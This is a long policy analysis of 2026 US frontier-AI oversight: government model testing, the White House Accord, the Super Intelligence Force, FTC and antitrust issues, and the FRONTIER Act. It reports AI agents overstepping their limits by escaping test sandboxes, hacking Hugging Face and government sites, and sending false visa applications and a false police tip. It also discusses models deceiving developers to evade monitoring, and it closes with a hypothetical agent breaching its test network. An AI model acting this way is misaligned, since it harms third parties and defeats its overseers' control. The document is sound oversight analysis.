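It's unclear which companies have joined. Attending a briefing doesn't commit a company to anything, and press accounts of the framework don't mention any company that has formally signed up or any model that has completed the process. OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 before the order existed, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 in June came more than a month before officials finished the framework, so neither counts as participation.

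The two testing arrangements differ in several ways:

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The Commerce Department | The NSA decides which models are covered; several agencies review them |
| Risks tested | Cyber, biological and chemical, among others | Cyber |
| Models | Those a company agrees to provide | Closed models that pass the classified threshold |
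| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None |
| How it can end | Either side withdraws | A company withdraws, or a president revokes the order |

### What voluntary testing can and can't do

Some critics object that a dangerous developer can decline to take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, complained of "secret, voluntary rules" in Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies most willing to submit their models are probably also the most willing to test them properly in private, so a voluntary scheme may miss the developers that most need testing. OpenAI has since called for mandatory testing.

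Defenders reply that a voluntary scheme was available immediately. BGR calls it "a workable starting point", and the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says it could become the foundation for more substantial oversight. This defense has some merit. Biden's officials spent nearly 15 months on a mandatory reporting rule and never finished it, while CAISI got five leading companies to accept tests without any new law. A licensing system would also need far more staff than $10 million a year can pay for, and a staff shortage would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

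Voluntary testing may also make companies more candid. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards shows the government the worst the model can do. If officials could use the results to deny it a license, the developer might share less or have its lawyers supervise every conversation. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent shows what cooperation can achieve, although mandatory testing could also allow quiet repairs.

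A more serious weakness of the June framework is that it covers only cyber risks. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold. CAISI's agreements fill part of this gap, since its tests cover biological and chemical weapons, but the agreements contain no published standard for how much biological capability is too much.

Testing shortly before release also can't prevent harm that a model does earlier in development. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar break-ins by its own models. These happened during the companies' own tests. The August version of the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The voluntary practices that CAISI and its partners issued in the fall address these incidents more directly.

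Advocates of both stronger and lighter regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors lighter regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden (Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). The Fable 5 order had given him some grounds for that fear.

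The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and detailed results could show criminals which models to use. But the government could publish the rules on who reviews a model, how long they keep it and how a company can dispute a decision without revealing any test questions. It could also publish short summaries of completed tests, so that outsiders could check claims like Anthropic's about Fable 5's safeguards.

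Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. The government helps choose the trusted partners, and a security company that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find and fix flaws the competitors don't know about. Nolan reports that critics worry Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Companies with less advanced models seemed likely to be left out, so they would avoid the paperwork but wouldn't know what rules they would face if they caught up. Semafor found that some might decline a review because they knew too little about it.

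Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work, "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI is a civilian agency, but that hasn't made it independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money, while others fear that political officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders would find it hard to notice such changes because the reports are no longer public.

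## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord begins to apply while a developer is still training its model, before the government's tests.

The Accord followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI's agents escaped their test safeguards several times and hacked Hugging Face and government websites, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. After the signing, it emerged that Anthropic's agents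 had sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August, and that one of its models had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

### What the companies promised

The signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text is one page, plus a page of signatures, and describes four layers of control. Reuters reported that the White House announced dates for each layer on December 3, after meeting the companies.

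| Layer | Its job | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Process announced by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
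| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

These were the latest terms as of early December.

Public companies already check their finances in much the same way. Managers set controls, an internal audit team tests them, an outside accounting firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. Congress required much of this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal. But financial auditors work from published accounting standards, and the law limits the other services they can sell to a client. Investors can read the auditor's opinion, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to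 prison.

The Accord has no equivalent of these rules. It sets no level of performance that the controls must reach and no finding that would require a company to stop training or delay a release. The signers agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so for now the companies are writing their own rules. Under the December timetable, the companies will also hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Until those standards exist, an auditor can't judge whether a company meets them, though it could use the time to learn how the company works.

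The Accord also does not define an independent auditor. Each company can choose and pay its own, and nothing prevents it from hiring a firm that wants to sell it other services. The company decides which models, records and employees the auditor can examine. California enacted a process for validating AI auditors in the fall, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and companies could use it to choose a more credible auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require independent evaluation.

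The auditor's report goes to the board committee and does not have to be published or sent to the government, so a damaging report could stay inside the company. The committee's power may also be limited. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also has no expiry date, and a company can leave at any time. The signers accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, but did not ask Congress to do so now.

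The Accord still goes further than federal law. No federal statute requires a frontier developer to hire a safety auditor or give independent directors responsibility for its models. Some of the Accord's promises are also easy to check because they have December dates. By January, each company should be able to name its auditor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

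The Force has 120 days to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities, with recommendations for overseeing the technology. The report is due on February 1, 2027, if the 120 days run from Trump's announcement. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from October 15, when the Force adopted its charter, which would move the due date to February 12.

At that first meeting, the Force also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the Accord. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to a White House account that Bloomberg reported,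 attendees didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

The Force has gone furthest beyond the Accord on incident reporting, since the Accord's four layers keep information inside the company. In October, after learning of the visa applications, the Force announced what Axios called an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents immediately and fix the damage. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". In an October 17 interview quoted by MeriTalk, Clayton said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". He used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and he rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

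Clayton is right that a developer shouldn't escape responsibility because its software acted without instructions. But his warning doesn't create a legal duty to report. A binding rule would need authority from a statute, such as the Defense Production Act, which Biden's officials relied on. The Force has not announced that it will use that act.

Companies have practical reasons to comply anyway. Ferguson can investigate them, Michael helps decide what technology the Pentagon buys, and every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June. These pressures may lead companies that want good relations with the administration to report incidents promptly. But they don't define a reportable incident, protect a company that reports in good faith, or ensure that the next administration will want the reports.

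The Force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The Justice Department has set up a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases and deal with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the department's task force will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and evaluating companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors could treat a company more leniently if it had working controls like those described in the Accord, which would give the Accord's promises some legal value without making them compulsory.

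### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

The Accord's promises become enforceable mainly when a company misleads people about whether it is keeping them. To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

If a developer tells customers that an independent auditor has confirmed its safety controls, but the auditor has only read a summary the developer wrote, the FTC could bring a case over that claim. The FTC would have little basis for a case if the developer instead admitted that it had missed the deadline and had no auditor.

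The commission has brought cases over safety claims about AI before. In 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

The FTC's current investigation could test frontier developers' claims in a similar way. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news of the investigation broke on September 30, a day after the Accord. On October 14, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. With both marketing materials and incident records,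 the FTC can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

The demands are a way to gather evidence and don't mean that either company broke the law. Most of the known incidents predate the Accord, so a case about them would probably rest on the companies' earlier safety claims.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if nobody made a false claim. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This standard might cover an agent that breaks into a website and exposes its users' data. It would be harder to apply to a dangerous model that hasn't hurt anyone yet, because the agency would have to show that injury was likely.

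There are several limits to enforcing safety promises this way:

- A company can protect itself by promising less. A claim to have "robust safeguards" is hard to disprove, and a company that "will aim" to hold a board meeting has not guaranteed one.
- A company can openly change its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to delay some potentially dangerous work on its own if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Once customers know about a change like this, the old promise no longer misleads them.
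- The penalties often come late. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) mentions civil penalties, but a first deception case often ends only in an order to behave better. Facebook paid no fine when it settled charges over its privacy promises in 2011. It paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.
- Courts want FTC orders to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it told the company to have reasonable data security without saying what that meant. An order to train AI "safely" would have the same problem.

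Enforcement also depends on Ferguson, who helps lead a task force that reports to the president. He has said existing laws will apply to bad conduct, but he has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A future chairman might pursue these cases more or less vigorously, even if the Accord and the law stay the same.

Other enforcers can act if the FTC doesn't. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Investors and regulators can also bring claims under securities law if a company misleads shareholders about its controls.

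### Antitrust

Companies can also get into legal trouble for making safety promises together with competitors. On September 18, eleven days before the Accord, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide, who they say will get less for their money if progress slows.

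The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to rivals being allowed "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

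Supporting a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, but the legal argument has some support in precedent. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the society couldn't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

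The Accord is easier to defend under antitrust law because it commits companies to audits and controls, not to releasing fewer or weaker models. Crowell & Moring warns that the promise to meet regularly and set standards may still raise antitrust concerns. The risk would grow if the companies used those meetings to agree on when to release models or how quickly to train them.

The White House's approval doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. Amodei saw this problem and suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Defense Production Act offers a similar protection by giving companies an antitrust defense for actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved through a formal process. The Attorney General must find, among other things, that an agreement with less effect on competition couldn't reasonably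 achieve the same purpose. There's no public sign that the administration has used this process for the Accord.

### The 2023 commitments

President Biden also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing their models, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

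In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

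The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. Of the companies that later signed the Accord, Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Meta 67 and Nvidia 50. xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, so it has no score.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. On the promise to protect model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through their testing agreements.

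The study is better evidence about whether outsiders could verify the promises than about whether companies kept them. Outsiders couldn't verify many of the promises, since most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues could count only what companies published. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its word, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. A company with a high score might have done the same things without signing.

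The companies' 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues. Nobody formally canceled them when President Trump revoked Biden's order. They survived the change of president more easily than the reporting rule did, partly because they required nothing of the new administration.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them, and allow the public to verify compliance. The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by specifying an auditor and a board committee, with dates. But its commitments are much the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI, and it does not set a required level of safety. Its biggest weakness is verification, which the companies could do much to fix themselves by publishing each auditor's name, the scope of its work and a summary of its findings, with sensitive security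 details removed.

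## The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would legally require several things that companies only promise under the Accord, including outside audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as cosponsors. The L.A. Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the bill's rules the strongest yet proposed at the federal level.

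Trahan published an outline of a tougher version on November 19. Obernolte has not agreed to it, and as of November 26 only the July version existed as a full bill.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, so Congress can't vote on it. This one covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier developers. The sponsors split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reported. The FRONTIER Act contains only the part on frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

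Some accounts confuse the two texts. Both would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside assessments, and both would limit state laws. But the sponsors made four changes that matter here:

- The June draft placed its main duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The July bill uses several tiers, with tests of both revenue and AI spending.
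- The draft would have established CAISI in law and authorized $100 million a year for it in fiscal 2027 to 2029, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI and authorizes no money.
- The draft protected whistleblowers, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum. The July bill does not.
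- The draft's limits on state laws would have expired after three years, as in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's limits have no end date.

Hendrix reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft's limits on state laws, endorsed the July bill, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases.

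### Who would have to comply

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents; obey emergency orders |
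| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use; register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

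The duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources don't
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
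- evade the control of its developer or user

The sponsors designed the tiers to spare small companies. Jay Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). His office argues that a spending test lets smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

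The spending test does this well, but the revenue test creates a gap. A start-up that raised $4 billion, spent it all on training and had nothing to sell yet would stay in the lowest tier, even though it could be training one of the most powerful models in the world. It would have no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. It would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders, which helps after something goes wrong, but the higher tiers are meant to prevent that. Dropping the revenue test would close the gap without affecting any company that spends less than $1 billion.

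The bill would require Commerce to consider efficiency improvements when it reviews the compute threshold. Such improvements are usually a reason to lower the threshold, but Commerce could only raise it.

The FRONTIER Act also has some drafting errors. The definition of an affiliate, which decides whose revenue and spending count together, covers control "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, it would leave out a laboratory that its parent company owns directly. A court might well ignore the omission, but Congress could easily correct it.

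### Frameworks and model reports

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish one, or 90 days from when it reached the tier, if that came later. The framework would have to explain how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests its models against them
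- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally
- gets third parties to assess the risks and its safeguards
- protects unpublished model weights
- responds to serious incidents

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The duty to comply is the biggest change from companies' current voluntary policies. The government could fine a developer for ignoring its own framework even if the developer had never misled a customer, which the FTC can't easily do now.

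A company could still weaken its framework, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days of a significant change, and the new version would have to meet Commerce's minimum requirements. The framework's protection would therefore depend on how strict those requirements were. An Under Secretary could write demanding ones or little more than a list of topics.

Every frontier developer, including the smallest, would also have to publish a report when it released a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the company's risk assessments and their results. Companies could remove trade secrets and security details, but they would have to say what kind of information they had removed and send Commerce the full version. They could delay publication when they released a model confidentially for security reasons.

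Large developers would also have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This addition is valuable because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

### Audits, assessments and who pays for them

The bill provides for two kinds of outside review. An auditor checks each year whether a large developer follows its own framework. A licensed assessor, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization", judges whether a very large developer's framework and other safety measures are good enough. The assessor's job is more important, because a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

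The assessor would report at least every six months, sending its findings to Commerce and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the assessor would have seven more days to say whether its response was enough. The auditor and the assessor could see unredacted records and interview staff. The company would publish a redacted version of each report.

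The assessor would measure safety against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a sensible way to think about a dangerous technology, but it sets no upper limit on the danger. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people:

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

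At $13 million per life, roughly the value federal regulators use, the expected loss is $1.3 billion a year. If the same model produced $10 billion of benefits a year, it could pass. Most people would want stricter protection, and a company is likely to overestimate its model's benefits. Commerce could reduce the problem by setting minimum standards for assessments.

The FRONTIER Act would let a very large developer choose its assessor. Critics of private auditing worry that an assessor will go easy on a company that pays it. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere.

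To address this concern, the bill would have Commerce license assessors and check their independence from the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke a license if models the assessor approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the market for assessors was working. For the yearly audit, the bill bans financial ties and payments that depend on the result. The AI auditing institute AVERI praised the auditing provisions, though with reservations about the bill, in *What They're Saying*, a collection from Lori Trahan's office.

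These protections are much better than the Accord's, which doesn't define an independent auditor. But for licensed assessors, the bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to Commerce. It also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless someone can prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some legal protection makes sense, because few firms would take the job if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But under the bill, the main punishment for careless work would be losing the license, which depends on an official being willing to revoke it.

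The duty to hire an assessor would also start only after Commerce had licensed one with room for new clients. A very large developer would then have a year to comply. Commerce would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, but the bill sets no date for the first license. If no organization qualified, or Commerce delayed licensing, the assessments would not begin.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

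A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to Commerce, starting when it learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

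If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident do not have to cause harm to qualify. That is a good choice, because reports of a stolen model or a loss of control are most useful before anyone gets hurt.

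Commerce would keep the reports confidential, though state attorneys general could ask to receive them. From 2028, Congress and the president would get yearly summaries that didn't name companies. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, promoted it in a release from Lori Trahan's office by describing an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," but the bill would probably keep the report on that escape confidential.

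Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That slightly overstates the problem, since any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the bill wouldn't protect an employee who was fired for doing so. Employees also couldn't use that channel to report other violations, such as a misleading audit.

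Obernolte has a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to Broadband Breakfast. Whistleblower protections arguably belong in that bill because they should apply beyond frontier developers. But if Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, the people most likely to know that a company was hiding an incident would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Penalties, cost and expiry

Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. A very large developer that refused to hire an assessor for a year could owe up to $365 million. A developer falls into that tier only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. For a company near that threshold, the fine could equal about 11 percent of a year's AI spending, which is a serious penalty. It would be much less serious for a company that spends several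 times as much.

Commerce couldn't impose these fines itself. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to sue. If both sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait for the federal one. State enforcement would therefore help most when the federal government didn't sue.

The sponsors say compliance would cost small companies little, and the bill's tiers support that claim. The cost to large companies is less clear, since neither side has produced a widely accepted estimate. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, a company that had spent $1 billion on AI over three years would pay about 1.5 percent of its average yearly AI spending, which seems affordable. Staff time and delays could cost more than the auditor's fee, and a company racing a competitor to release a model might care most about the delays. However, the bill doesn't require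 an assessor's approval before release, so an audit wouldn't normally delay a model.

The cost to the government is more worrying. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that the July bill creates an Under Secretary but no organization to support one. The July bill also drops the June draft's special hiring authority, which would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual federal salaries. It lets Commerce charge fees, but only to cover the cost of registering companies.

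Congress could still provide the money in a spending bill and pass the CAISI provisions separately, but it would be a mistake to rely on this. The Under Secretary would have six months to write rules on frameworks and assessors, and would then have to license assessors and review every incident report developers file. With no budget, the office would struggle more than CAISI does to test models on $10 million a year.

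The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so the duties it imposes would continue until Congress repealed or changed them. A hostile administration could weaken them sooner by raising the thresholds, writing lenient rules or understaffing the office.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the Secretary concludes that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or something narrower, such as access by certain customers, and could allow the activity to continue if the company added particular safeguards.

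The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which arguably includes a present risk of a disaster that is still some way off. A Secretary might restrict a model that could help terrorists make a weapon next year, on the grounds that the risk exists today. A company would reply that "imminent" must mean the harm is close, and a court might agree. Congress should settle the question before an emergency.

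The process has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary decision that the risk exists. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond or fix the problem first. If there isn't time, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then hold it and decide within 30 days. Commerce has to show the company the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
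3. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. Before it ends, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings of fact.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding each time.

Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The company could apply at any time to have it lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

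Courts could review a final order but generally not a provisional one. A company that requested a hearing on day 10 might get a decision on day 40 and a final order on day 45, so it might have to wait more than six weeks to sue. If it requested the hearing on day 1, the provisional order would have to end by day 38. In court, the company would have to show that the final order was arbitrary or unlawful, and the order would normally stay in force during the case.

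The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself violates the Constitution. This may not help a company that accepts that the power is constitutional but says the Secretary used it to punish the company's speech. Anthropic won a retaliation claim of that kind against the Pentagon in August. If the Secretary retaliated through a provisional order, the company might have to wait for a final order before raising the claim.

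Had this process applied in the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic would have received a description of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and a right to see the evidence at a hearing. Congress would have learned of the order within three days. But Commerce lifted its restrictions after 18 days, so an identical provisional order could have begun and ended without ordinary court review. The Secretary would also have chosen the hearing officer. A quick review by a judge or an independent panel would be better protection against a mistaken or vindictive order, and the order could stay in effect during the review.

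The process would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might be able to send another Fable 5 letter despite this apparent ban. In June, Lutnick justified his letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. The government could call that an export problem rather than a catastrophic risk and keep using export law. Anthropic could respond that a cyber weapon in foreign hands is the kind of risk the bill describes.

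An order would also cover modified versions of a model and new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them to violate it. Anyone else who had already downloaded published weights could keep using them. An order would therefore be much more useful against closed models, or before a developer publishes the weights.

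### Trahan's November revision

Trahan's November 19 outline would change the July bill in six main ways.

| Subject | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Government office | An Under Secretary with no dedicated office or budget | An Office of AI Security |
| Access for evaluators | Auditors and licensed assessors get what is "reasonably necessary" | Guaranteed access |
| Fixing problems | Assessors recommend corrections, and companies must respond | The government can order specific corrections |
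| Incidents | The four kinds described above | Near misses as well |
| AI-led AI research | Covered only by the general duties, including those on internal use | New disclosure and audit duties |
| State laws | Blocks new state duties on developers in several areas | Blocks only weaker state laws |

Giving Commerce the power to order corrections would fill the largest gap in the July bill. If an assessor found that a company stored its weights carelessly, the company would have to say what it planned to do, and Commerce would receive the assessor's opinion of that plan. Commerce could write rules requiring corrections in some circumstances, but the July text gives it no clear power to order a particular fix. It could try to get an emergency order, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies may object that they understand their systems better than officials do. That is a good reason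 to let a company propose an equally effective fix, but it should still have to correct a known danger.

The duties on AI-led research concern "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, mention disclosure and audit requirements. A developer using AI this way could build much more capable systems before releasing anything, so outsiders who watched only its public models would be late to notice. Most developers already use AI to write code, so Trahan will need a clear test for how much research a company can hand over to AI before the duties apply.

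As of November 26, no bill text had yet followed the outline, according to Broadband Breakfast, so it is too early to judge details such as deadlines or what counts as a near miss. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

She may not need Obernolte in the House next year, when Democrats will have a majority. But she will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, and Obernolte would be a useful ally in getting both. Saxena reported that in September he hoped for a November hearing on the July bill and a December floor vote on a combined package.

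### If an agent leaves its test environment

Suppose a very large developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on an isolated network. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an alarm goes off. By 3 p.m., engineers have confirmed that the agent reached the internet and entered another company's server, and they shut it down. Nobody is in physical danger, and the model's weights are safe.

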